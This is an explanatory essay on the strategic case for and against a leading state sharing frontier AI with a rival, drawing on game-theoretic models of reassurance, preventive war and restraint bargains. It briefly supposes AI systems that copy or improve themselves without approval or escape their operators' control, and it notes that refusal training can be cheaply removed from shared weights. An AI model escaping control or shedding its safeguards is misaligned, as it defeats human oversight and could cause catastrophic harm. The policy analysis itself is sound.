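# Sharing Frontier AI with a Rival: Reassurance Gained and Catastrophic Risk Added

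## What sharing frontier AI means and which risks it touches

Sharing frontier AI with a rival means that a state leading in artificial intelligence gives a competing state some use of its most capable systems. A rival that is refused access may fear that the leader will soon overpower it, and may rush its own development or attack while it still can. But sharing gives one more government a technology that could help people make weapons of mass destruction or could escape its operators' control. Both choices carry some risk of catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of a nuclear war or worse, up to human extinction.

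In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos, an American model that China could not get, caused this kind of fear in Beijing. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reported that Chinese officials worried in private that it could become an offensive cyber weapon, just as Xi Jinping was preparing to meet Donald Trump. A month earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), the Chinese authorities had met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's own best models. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and the limits may never become policy, but concern about a model China could not get had at least helped to prompt the discussion.

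### The parties and what they would share

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a leader that hands over a model two generations old is not sharing frontier AI. The core of a frontier system is its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run and alter the model.

A holder is any actor that can run a given frontier model without anyone else's permission. A government, a company, or a criminal group with a stolen copy can be a holder. A ministry that uses a foreign model through an online account is not one, because the owner can close the account.

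The leader is the state ahead in AI capability, and the laggard is its rival. Most writers on the subject have the United States and China in mind. American companies own the American models, so the US government would be sharing something it does not own. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that this matters less than it seems, because the government can buy what it needs from the companies, and foreign governments may assume close ties whether or not these exist. After AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, became superhuman at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the firm's abilities as an extension of American state power.

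### The forms of sharing

The table below lists the ways a leader can share AI with a rival, from the least sharing to the most. The first row is safety sharing, in which the leader shares methods for making AI safer or more secure but not the capabilities themselves. The other rows are forms of capability sharing.

| Form | What the laggard receives | What it can do | Does it become a holder? |
|---|---|---|---|
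| Safety methods | Techniques for making AI safer or more secure | Apply them to its own models | No |
| Monitored access over a network | Answers from a model on the leader's machines | Use the model for whatever the leader allows, until the leader cuts the connection | No |
| Controlled deployment | A model on hardware that blocks copying of the weights and removal of the safeguards | Run the model on its own soil, without copying or altering it | Only if the controls fail or the leader keeps no means of stopping the model |
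| Full weights | A copy of the model | Run it without limit, retrain it, strip out its safeguards, pass it on | Yes |
| Training knowledge | The methods behind the model | Build the model and its successors, given enough chips and data | Yes, after its first successful training run |
| Joint project | A part in building the next system and in decisions about it | Learn the methods and influence the design | Depends on whether either state can run the result alone |

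A leader has to check what it is giving away even when it shares safety methods, which seem the easiest case. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of a technique that reliably makes an AI system less likely to copy or improve itself without human approval. A leader could share this unilaterally and out of self-interest if the technique lowers overall global risk and reveals nothing sensitive about the leader's commerce or national security.

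The largest step in the table is from controlled deployment to full weights. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to the weights can cheaply undo this training. A laggard with the weights therefore decides which safeguards to keep, and the leader cannot recall the copy. Network access gives the laggard much less independence. It may also reassure the laggard less, because the leader can withdraw the service in a crisis, when the laggard would need it most.

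Training knowledge comes after the weights in the table because it lasts longer. A copied model falls behind as the frontier advances, but a state that has learned how to train such models can keep up on its own. The joint project goes furthest because it also gives the rival a say in what the two states build. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) trace one version of the idea to the Acheson-Lilienthal and Baruch plans of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled atomic energy. They warn that the AI version faces some of the same long-standing obstacles.

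Some proposals fall outside the table. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish between sharing development resources (chips, data, expertise), access to finished systems, and the money that AI earns. Money is the most flexible of the three, but sharing it would do little about the fear described above, because a rival that receives a share of the profits is still just as exposed to the leader's model.

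### The security dilemma

A state that lags in AI can fear the leader even if the leader has no hostile plans. This is a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, which became the standard account of the problem, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) contrasted this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone but burglars. Between states, no authority enforces the rules, and most means of protection can also be used to attack.

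Jervis's example is the British navy. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet of that size could also raid any other state's coast, cut off its trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy before the First World War, Britain objected that it could only be a weapon of attack. The Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis judged this half correct. The German navy was an instrument against Britain, but the British overlooked that their own fleet already held German colonies and trade hostage.

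Jervis identified two conditions that make the security dilemma milder. The first is that defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, so a state can arm for defence without alarming others. The second is that defence is easier than attack, so a state can make itself safer without making its neighbour much less safe. Frontier AI does not meet the first condition well. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI could improve cybersecurity but is also a potent tool for undermining cyber defence, and a general-purpose model can do both. They add that nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, so each side has to guess at the other's strength. Experts disagree about whether frontier AI meets the second condition.

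Sharing would ease the dilemma for the laggard, which would feel safer having what the leader has. But it would worsen the dilemma for the leader, which would face a rival armed with the leader's own best system. The leader's government would then have to ask the question that the laggard's government was asking before. Present goodwill on either side doesn't settle that question because, as Jervis observed, leaders cannot bind their successors.

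### Reassurance and costly signals

Reassurance means lowering a rival's belief that it will face attack or coercion. A leader can either reduce its own ability to overpower the rival, for instance by letting the rival keep pace, or persuade the rival that it has no wish to. Promises alone are weak evidence of intentions, since a state that planned an attack would make the same promises. Persuasion therefore requires a costly signal, an act that is informative because a state with hostile aims would be less willing to take it.

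The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out when such signals succeed. The central result of his *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a version of his model in numbers. Two states each choose to cooperate or to compete:

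- A benign state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits a partner that cooperates.
- A hostile state gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if it exploits a partner that cooperates.
- Either kind gets 0 if both compete and −1 if the other side exploits it.

Neither state knows whether the other is benign or hostile. Let *t* stand for trust, the probability that the other state is benign. If benign states cooperate and hostile ones compete, a benign state can expect a payoff of 2*t* − (1 − *t*) from cooperating and *t* from competing. Cooperating is the better choice only when *t* is at least one half. Below that, two benign states will compete even though both would prefer to cooperate, which is the security dilemma in its simplest form.

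Kydd's solution is a first round with different stakes. Suppose that α scales every payoff in that round, and that the states cooperate in the second round only if both cooperated in the first. On the payoffs above, a hostile state loses α by cooperating early, because it forgoes exploiting its partner immediately. A benign state loses only α(1 − 2*t*). Both kinds expect a reward of 2*t* in the second round. Cooperation therefore distinguishes benign states from hostile ones when α lies between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). With smaller stakes, hostile states also cooperate and wait until the second round to exploit their partner. With larger stakes, even benign states will not risk cooperating. If *t* is 0.2, the range runs from 0.4 to about 0.67, and if *t* is 0.1, it runs only from 0.2 to 0.25. Distrustful states therefore have to start with smaller stakes, and they have a narrower range to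 choose from.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on people in a laboratory. Signals at intermediate stakes worked best, as Kydd's theory predicts. But the players cooperated much less often than the model implies, even when both were benign, and low initial trust did more harm than predicted. Governments may behave differently from laboratory subjects, but the experiment gives some reason to expect reassurance to work less well than the model predicts.

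The forms of sharing can be roughly ranked by how much the leader puts at stake. A hostile leader gives up almost nothing by sharing safety methods, so the laggard can learn little about the leader's aims from that. Sharing full weights is informative because a hostile leader would lose much of the advantage it meant to use, but a benign leader also risks a heavy loss if the laggard turns out to be hostile. The forms also differ in when the leader bears the cost. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes sunk costs, which the sender bears from the start, from installment costs, which come later. In those terms, a copy of the weights is mostly a sunk cost, and network access that the leader keeps open year after year is closer to an installment cost.

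None of this helps if the distrust is justified. *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (Kydd 2007) concludes in its historical chapters that most Cold War mistrust was justified because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy.

### Three routes to catastrophe

A leader deciding whether to share has to distinguish three catastrophic risks: war between the rivals, deliberate misuse, and accident or loss of control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise separates its research questions about war or sabotage from those about proliferation and misuse. Advocates of sharing expect it to make war less likely, and both sides of the debate accept that it makes misuse more likely. They disagree about its effect on accidents.

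A state that is behind in AI might launch a preventive attack, one made now because it expects to be weaker later. It would fear its rival gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Patell and Guest doubt that AI can deliver such a lead, but a government that believes it can might still attack. Sharing addresses this fear directly. It does less about other paths to war that Rendall and colleagues describe, such as shorter decision times in a crisis and pressure to hand nuclear launch decisions to machines, since two states with equally good models can still automate their forces. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because sharing can prevent little preventive war if such a war is already very unlikely. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's seemingly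 harmless computing, though they think the risk would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

Deliberate misuse means using a system to cause mass harm, for instance by designing a biological weapon. Clare and colleagues count this among the main drawbacks of wider access. The misuse could come from people outside the laggard's leadership, because officials, contractors and laboratories working for its government would gain access to the system, as would anyone who stole it from them. Under network access, the leader can at least watch for dangerous requests, which it cannot do after handing over the weights.

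Loss of control occurs when an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it. According to Rendall and colleagues, a race between states makes this more likely because it leaves less time for safety research and tempts developers to loosen restraints. Patell and Guest add that fear of the leader could push other governments into reckless development. If sharing calms that fear, it should reduce the danger. But sharing also increases the number of actors who have the technology. Rendall and colleagues cite the "unilateralist's curse," in which several actors can each take a dangerous step alone, so the least cautious one decides for everybody. Sharing would therefore reduce the risk of losing control if the trailing state is careful and has less reason to hurry, but increase it if that state is careless and gains a better model.

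Writers who accept all three dangers reach four different positions on what a leader should do. The first is to share capabilities to reassure the laggard, which can then keep pace and has less reason to attack or rush. The second is to share only in exchange for restraint, as Cullen O'Keefe proposes in "Chips for Peace". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes that proposal as a bargain in which states regulate AI domestically and share its benefits, while limiting essential supplies to states that stay out. The third is to share safety methods but not capabilities. The fourth is to share nothing, on the view that new holders are the greater danger or that a secure lead gives the leader time to get safety right.

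## The case for sharing: a rival that keeps pace has less reason to attack or rush

The argument for sharing starts from the laggard's fear that the leader will soon overpower it. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* says China would then have to choose between permanent subordination and military action, perhaps limited strikes or cyberattacks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on the idea that rivals would sabotage any attempt at AI dominance. Mazarr (2026), however, doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

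A leader worried that its rival will attack or rush can try to remove the rival's reason for doing so. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, argues that the United States and China would probably both be better off if they stopped racing and obtained transformative AI at the same time, which would preserve the balance of power between them. Sharing is one way for both countries to obtain it at the same time.

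### The commitment problem

A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its strength later. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed how this commitment problem can cause war even when neither side is misinformed. Political scientists had mostly attributed war to a lack of information. War is costly, so there is always some settlement both sides would prefer, and on this account they miss it because one side misjudges the other's strength or resolve. Powell thought this gave an odd reading of some wars. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s, but it became more willing to fight as it learned more. Days before the war, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

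Powell's alternative explanation is a shift in power. A state that expects to grow stronger would rather make concessions to its opponent now than fight. It can hand over some benefits today, but it can only promise the rest for a time when it will be strong enough to break its word. If the shift is large and fast enough, the promises it would keep are worth less to the opponent than a war fought now. With AI, the leader is the state growing stronger, so the laggard is the one with a reason to attack.

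Suppose a leader and a laggard in AI compete for a prize worth 1 in each of four periods. A war now would decide who gets all four prizes and reduce the laggard's payoff by 0.15. The laggard would win with probability 0.5 now, but only 0.1 from the second period on, once the leader's AI has matured. Attacking now is therefore worth 4 × 0.5 − 0.15 = 1.85 to the laggard.

To keep the peace, the leader can concede the entire first period, which is worth 1. After that, it will concede only what the laggard could get by fighting then, which is 3 × 0.1 − 0.15 = 0.15. The laggard has no reason to believe a larger promise, because the leader would have no incentive to keep it. Peace therefore gives the laggard at most 1.15, so it attacks. Both states know these numbers, and both would prefer a peaceful settlement that gave the laggard 1.85.

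Suppose the leader shares enough capability to keep the laggard's chance of winning a later war at 0.4. The laggard's threat to fight later is worth 3 × 0.4 − 0.15 = 1.05, and the leader will honour a settlement of that size. Peace can then yield the laggard 2.05, so it no longer gains by attacking.

| Laggard's later odds of winning | Value of attacking now | Most that peace can yield | Laggard's better choice |
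|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (no sharing) | 1.85 | 1.15 | Attack |
| One third (threshold) | 1.85 | 1.85 | Neither is better |
| 0.4 (sharing) | 1.85 | 2.05 | Peace |

The leader gains from this too. If the rival's later odds of winning are 0.4, the leader has to concede only 0.8 of the first prize to match what the rival would get by attacking, which leaves the leader with 2.15 of the total of 4. If war would also reduce the leader's payoff by 0.15, fighting now would give it only 1.85.

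The example assumes that the leader sets the terms in every period and so never concedes more than it must. Powell uses this bargaining rule in a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*. His 2006 article lets the leader concede everything except what it could secure for itself by fighting. If a later war would reduce the leader's payoff by 0.15 as well, peace without sharing could then yield the rival 1.45. This is still too little to prevent the attack, though the threshold falls from a third to about 0.23.

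The more a war would destroy, the less reason a declining state has to attack. In Powell's version with very patient states, where war destroys a share *d* of everything at stake, the declining state attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war destroys a tenth, a fall of about 0.11 is enough. If it destroys half, no fall is large enough. An all-out nuclear war would surely destroy more than half, so the argument for sharing applies mainly to attacks that the lagging state believes it can keep limited.

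### Why pledges and burnt money fall short

A leader might hope to calm the laggard without giving up any of its advantage. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could do this by committing itself not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries, which they call "trampling." They consider four kinds of costly signal. Sunk costs and installment costs, which the sender pays at once or over time, fall due whatever it does later. The other two kinds depend on its later conduct:

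- Tying hands creates a cost that the sender pays later, and only if it breaks its word. A public pledge does this if breaking it would damage the sender's reputation.
- A reducible cost is one the sender pays at once but can recover by keeping its word. The United States could house a large number of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if it attacked anyone.

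Two problems weaken all four. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a country's behaviour while others can still constrain it is weak evidence of how it would behave with a decisive strategic advantage. A sum of money that seems enormous now might also be trivial to a country made rich by AI. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions change, because governments change and because power may alter the people who hold it. In Patell and Guest's model, the laggard holds back only if the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive is no greater than the loss from a preventive war divided by the loss from being trampled. If being trampled is ten times as bad as the war, a chance of more than one in ten is enough to make the laggard attack, however sincere the leader is today.

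Sunk costs fail for another reason. Suppose a preventive war would cost the leader *c*, and an aggressive leader would gain *V* from using its advantage if no war came first. A restrained leader would pay at most *c* to prevent the war. An aggressive leader would pay up to *c* + *V*, because avoiding war would also give it the chance to dominate. A restrained leader would therefore refuse any payment that an aggressive leader would refuse, so no payment can show that a leader is restrained. Kydd's account of reassurance requires trustworthy states to be more willing than untrustworthy ones to pay for cooperation, but here the aggressive leader is more willing. Installment costs fail in the same way.

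Tying hands and reducible costs can still work, because they change what the leader would want to do later. If the penalty for trampling is at least as large as *V*, even an aggressive leader will hold back. But *V* could be enormous, and Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary when doing so seemed to benefit the country, or that foreign governments could punish a state that no longer needed them. They are more hopeful about less extreme cases. If a laggard is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether the United States would abuse one, modest reassurance may be enough to keep it from attacking.

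### What a transfer of capability changes

Sharing model weights is a sunk cost, like burning money, but it also raises the laggard's later odds, which burning money would leave at 0.1 in the example. With better odds, the laggard has less need to judge the leader's character, because even an aggressive leader has less to gain from a fight it might lose. Sharing also eases the type shift problem, since a more hostile government that takes office later inherits a smaller advantage.

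Patell and Guest do not make this argument. They ask how a state that has gained a decisive advantage could be trusted not to use it, and they treat preserving a balance of power, so that no state gains one, as out of scope. They come closest in discussing holding American assets in escrow for a fixed time, which might give other countries a chance to advance their own AI and restore some of the balance.

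Older work on war supports this step. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asked why a rising state would not give up some of its future power if that power was about to provoke a war. In his model, two states bargain over both territory and military capabilities, and each side's capabilities determine its odds in the next period. He proved that these states never fight, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been. The rising state can limit what it will be able to demand later by giving up capabilities now, so it no longer has to rely on promises.

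Chadefaux found historical cases of such bargains. Russia's victories over Turkey from 1769 alarmed Austria, and the partition of Poland in 1772 compensated Austria with territory. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States scrapped ships it had built or was still building, which eased British and Japanese fears of its growing fleet. These cases show that states do trade in the sources of power, but they support sharing AI less strongly than the theorem does, because the United States destroyed its surplus battleships rather than giving them to Japan, and Austria's compensation came at Poland's expense. Chadefaux suspects that many more such bargains go unrecorded because states quietly avoid provoking one another, which is plausible but hard to test.

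### The incentive to rush

A state that has fallen behind can still race to catch up, even if it does not attack. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, is self-defeating. They adopt two assumptions that advocates of racing make, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. On those assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and would have good reason to attack it.

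Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid that attack. China might fail to grasp the stakes, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to race against. The United States might hide its project, but the energy use, supply chains and movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might hold off because it thought it had a good chance of winning, but the race would then have to be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. If Chinese spies can steal the research, the race may gain the United States no lead, and if they can't, the project may provoke an attack.

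Winning the race would also be dangerous. An advantage large enough to overwhelm other militaries implies extremely fast progress, which would leave little time to learn how to control the AI system. Even if the system stayed under control, it could give the few people in charge of it enough power to end democracy in the country that built it.

Only the third way of avoiding an attack is relevant to sharing. Katzke and Futerman assume that the laggard can keep pace only by racing or stealing, but a leader that shares could let it keep pace without doing either. They instead propose that both states refrain from building superintelligence, under an agreement that each can verify. In their illustrative game, each state gets 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the one left behind gets 0. Refraining is then the better choice whenever a state thinks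 there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will refrain too, so verification could be far from perfect. If the two states shared superintelligence, neither would be left behind, but both would still have a system that might escape their control. Katzke and Futerman therefore support the claim that a lead is dangerous, but not the claim that sharing is the best response to it.

Sharing could also ease the more ordinary pressure to cut corners on safety. Brundage traces this pressure to distrust between rival developers and militaries in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. Sharing may also reduce the laggard's financial strain, since a laggard that receives capability from the leader does not have to bear the whole cost of developing it. Powell describes a second cause of war, in which a state attacks because deterring its opponent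 year after year would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to "some form of dictatorial government."

The example with four periods gives less support to the claim that sharing reduces the laggard's incentive to rush. Raising the laggard's odds by 0.1 in each of the last three periods gains it 0.3 in total, whether its odds start at 0.1 or 0.4. So a laggard that has received the leader's model would gain as much as before from rushing a little further ahead. Sharing reduces the incentive to rush only if falling far behind is worse for the laggard than the drop in its odds alone would make it. That may well be true if falling behind could mean losing independence altogether, but it is less likely if the laggard also hopes to win.

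### Why one transfer is not enough

So far the example has assumed that sharing holds the laggard's odds steady for good. A single transfer would not do that if the leader kept improving its own systems. Suppose the contest lasts five periods. A one-off transfer keeps the laggard's odds at 0.4 in the second period, but the leader's further progress then reduces them to 0.1. In the first period the laggard prefers to wait, because attacking is worth 2.35, while taking the first prize and keeping the option to attack next period is worth up to 2.45. In the second period, attacking is worth 1.45 and peace at most 1.15, so the laggard attacks. The transfer secures one period of peace, after which the leader has to fight an opponent armed with the leader's own technology.

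Chadefaux raises the same difficulty. A state that scraps some ships while its economy keeps growing reassures its rival only temporarily. A leader in AI is likewise unlikely to stop advancing. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. If the United States follows that advice, any model it shared would soon be outdated, and the rival would know this when deciding how much reassurance to take from it.

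Reassurance therefore requires the leader to keep sharing new capabilities, and the leader might break a promise to do so. Brundage observes that it is hard for a country to prove that it will keep a promise of long-term access to AI over the cloud. The leader cannot recall copies of the weights, but it can refuse to send the next model. Sharing training knowledge or running a joint project would provide longer-lasting reassurance, but the leader would have to give up more. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a shared AI programme under multilateral oversight to remove the incentive to strike first.

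How much a leader shares at once also matters. Powell discusses a model by the political scientist James Fearon in which each concession strengthens the other side and leads to new demands. The two states still avoid war as long as small concessions shift power only slightly, but a sudden large shift can lead to fighting. Chadefaux gives a state's first nuclear weapon as an example of such a shift, and warns that a state that concedes too much becomes the one with reason to fear the future. A leader that shared a much stronger model all at once could put itself in that position, so sharing smaller improvements steadily would be safer, if AI progress allows it.

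Frontier AI is also valuable to its owner outside of war. Chadefaux found that when the same asset brings both wealth and power, bargaining can fail if the rising state cares less about the future than its opponent does, because it will not give up enough today. He thinks autocratic leaders may be more patient than democratic ones, though he warns that this is hard to establish. If he is right, bargaining would be harder when a democracy leads in AI and an autocracy lags behind.

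It is also unclear how often power shifts fast enough for this to matter. In his later chapter, Powell notes that the shift has to be very large, and that a state that sees one coming can usually offset part of it by spending more on arms. The strongest statistical evidence he found for the mechanism came from American state legislatures, where parties that expect to lose power make their policies harder to undo. He left open how much the mechanism explains about war. For AI, the answer depends on whether a lead can grow faster than the laggard can offset it, for instance with more nuclear weapons or better cyber defences. If the lead cannot grow that fast, the laggard has little reason to attack, and sharing would do little to make the leader safer.

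## The case for sharing only in exchange for restraint

A leader that shares without conditions may gain nothing, since the laggard can accept the model and go on racing. The second position is therefore that the leader should help only if the laggard gives up the most dangerous work, and should supply other advances in return. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, worked out when two rivals would keep such a bargain without a higher authority to enforce it. Their title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries with civil nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

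### A race in which the leader can share

In Stafford and Trager's model, two states build up stocks of AI knowledge over many periods. The leader starts a certain number of discoveries ahead, and this number is the gap. Further up lies transformative AI, a breakthrough large enough to change the strategic situation and end the race. Neither state knows how many discoveries away it is. Each period has four steps:

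- Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
- A state that does research has a fixed chance of making a discovery. It also has a fixed chance of causing a failure, such as an accident or a tool that terrorists can adapt, and both states bear the harm.
- A discovery that moves the frontier forward has a fixed chance of being transformative AI. The state that gets there first gains in every later period, and the other loses in every later period.
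- If neither state has got there, the one that is ahead decides how much of its extra knowledge to hand over.

Ordinary discoveries also bring benefits as they arrive. A state gets the full benefit of a discovery if it alone has it, and splits the benefit if another state has it too.

Without a bargain, the two states usually race until one wins or falls so far behind that it gives up. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the bargain, they race from then on. The leader keeps its last discovery, which turns out to be transformative AI.

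In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, research produces a discovery 40% of the time, and one new discovery in ten is transformative AI. Each piece of knowledge yields 0.9 per period. For each state doing research, failures reduce every state's expected payoff by 0.25 per period. The winner of the race gains 1 per period, the loser loses 4, and both value the next period at 95% of the current one.

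With these numbers, the laggard would lose 1.25 per period by doing its own research, including the harm from its own failures. That research would produce knowledge only slightly faster than the bargain supplies it for free. By accepting the bargain, the laggard mainly gives up its chance of overtaking the leader and winning.

The leader is guaranteed first place and avoids the laggard's failures, but it also has a reason to cheat. A discovery is worth 0.45 per period to each state if both hold it, and 0.9 to the leader if only the leader does. Withholding one discovery therefore gains the leader an extra 0.45 in every later period, or about 9 in total after discounting.

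### Why the gap can be too small or too large

If the laggard were so far behind that it could never win, the leader would cheat. The leader would then lose only about 6.7 when the race resumed, from the laggard's failures and slightly faster learning, which is less than 9. But the leader would lose 100 if the laggard won the race to transformative AI, so even a small chance of that is enough to make the leader keep its word. A laggard that is close behind has such a chance.

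Stafford and Trager found that in this example the bargain holds only when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the laggard would rather race because it has a good chance of winning. If the lead is three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries. They call this the Goldilocks effect, and it arises when discoveries come often, each has a low chance of being transformative, ordinary AI is moderately valuable and the stakes of winning are high.

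High stakes help the bargain because they make the leader afraid of a race. If the loser loses only 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard in the example would accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader would never offer it. The bargain also depends on the value of ordinary AI. If that value is low, a laggard that is far enough behind stops racing even if it receives nothing, and if it is too high, the bargain fails at every gap.

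To use this result, a government would have to know roughly where it stood, and Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles. The Goldilocks effect also encourages racing early on, because a laggard too far behind to threaten anyone gets no offer until it is close enough to bargain. Iran's nuclear diplomacy offers a partial parallel. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), a former spokesman for Iran's negotiators said that after the country's secret nuclear work was exposed, they set out in 2003 to win the largest concessions they could in return for cooperation.

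### Why knowledge can work where cash fails

The leader could instead pay the laggard not to do research. Stafford and Trager tested this in an extended version of the model. While the laggard takes the money and does no research, the leader moves further ahead, so the laggard's threat to race weakens and the leader is willing to pay less. Eventually the laggard is too far behind for racing to be worthwhile, and the leader can stop paying. The laggard would expect this and resume research before that point, so the leader would stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so the deal fails from the start. A single large payment does no better, since the laggard can take it and race anyway.

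Sharing knowledge avoids this because the gap never grows. The laggard could go back to racing at any time, so the leader has to keep sharing. This advantage over cash is greatest when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far off. If discoveries come slowly, payments may last long enough to be worth accepting, and in some cases cash works and sharing does not.

Stafford and Trager mention cash and network access as ways to compensate a laggard without teaching it how the technology works. By the same logic, a laggard that only rents the leader's models would fall behind in its ability to build its own, which would weaken its threat to resume racing. The leader could then withdraw the service with less to lose. Sharing access while withholding the weights and methods is safer for the leader, but it doesn't sustain the threat that makes this bargain enforce itself.

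That feature is also a danger, because if the bargain breaks down for a reason outside the model, such as a change of government, the laggard is still almost as close behind the leader as it was at the start. Stafford and Trager accept that cash would be more robust against such shocks, because the gap between leader and laggard would grow, making a new race less likely.

### When one side cannot see what the other is doing

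Either side could cheat. The laggard might do hidden research while accepting the leader's discoveries, and the leader might hide discoveries it ought to share. Stafford and Trager studied the two problems separately.

In the first case, the laggard can conceal its research as long as it makes no use of what it finds and causes no failures. When secret research would benefit the laggard, the leader refuses to share. But sometimes the laggard does better by staying honest even though nobody is checking, for instance when transformative AI is many periods away, or when failures are likely or severe. The laggard then has little to gain from secret research, since it receives the leader's ordinary discoveries anyway.

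In the second case, the laggard cannot tell when the leader has discovered something, so the leader shares one piece of knowledge at fixed intervals. The gap between them then widens or narrows depending on how often the leader happens to make discoveries. If the gap closes, the leader has nothing left to share, and the laggard cannot tell whether the leader has been unlucky or is cheating. The deal therefore always has some chance of collapsing, but for some parameter values both sides still prefer it to a race.

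These results are encouraging for a bargain between states that do not trust each other's reports. But in each case one side still has full information, while two governments with secret AI projects could both lack it.

### What the bargain leaves unsettled

The laggard in this model agrees to lose because racing would be worse. In the numerical example, the knowledge it can expect to receive is worth about 35 to it, and the leader's eventual victory harms it by about the same amount. The laggard in the previous section could also attack before the leader became too strong, but Stafford and Trager leave conflict and sabotage to later work. If losing the race meant being at the leader's mercy, a laggard able to sabotage the leader's project might prefer sabotage to any amount of help with ordinary AI. The bargain could then slow the race without removing the motive for a preventive attack,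 because it guarantees that the leader wins.

Stafford and Trager also assume that knowledge carries no further risk once the leader has tested it. This is reasonable for design faults, which the laggard no longer has to discover for itself, but less so for misuse. They count harm from how a state uses or regulates a technology as a kind of failure, and an AI model that one government supervises well could do great harm under another. For a reader worried mainly about catastrophe, the fall in failures in Stafford and Trager's model is therefore best treated as an upper limit. Their model also leaves out spending on safety, which they study with Allan Dafoe in separate work on corner-cutting.

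It is also hard to separate what the laggard receives from what it gives up. In the model, ordinary discoveries and transformative AI lie on the same path, so every transfer brings the laggard closer to the technology it has promised not to build. Governments have faced the same problem with nuclear technology for more than half a century.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a test

Stafford and Trager use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as their example. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and countries with nuclear technology promised to share its peaceful uses. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear-armed states within a decade. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about forty have the means to build them.

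The negotiations fit the model fairly well. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should forbid transfers of nuclear weapons technology. Other governments, including allies of both, objected to a permanent division between countries with and without the bomb. A 1958 American intelligence estimate had judged several of them capable of building a weapon within ten years. From the second half of 1967 the superpowers revised the draft. Article III now required that inspections not hamper peaceful nuclear work, and Article IV committed the parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for such work. Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect here, with the superpowers making concessions because some countries were close to a bomb and most countries accepting because they were not too close. India, Israel and Pakistan,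 which never signed, all went on to build weapons.

Some historians doubt that the treaty was such a trade. Dane Swango, whose work Stafford and Trager discuss, argues that in 1968 the United States was not committed to helping the countries that gave up weapons, and that it shared technology with some that did not join the treaty. A forum of historians organised by H-Diplo/ISSF (2015) also rejected the simple story of a bargain and described the two superpowers as colluding to stop others from getting the bomb. According to research by Rebecca Davis Gibbons that Stafford and Trager cite, after India's nuclear explosion in 1974 most major suppliers began requiring countries to join non-proliferation agreements in return for help, and the prospect of help persuaded some to join.

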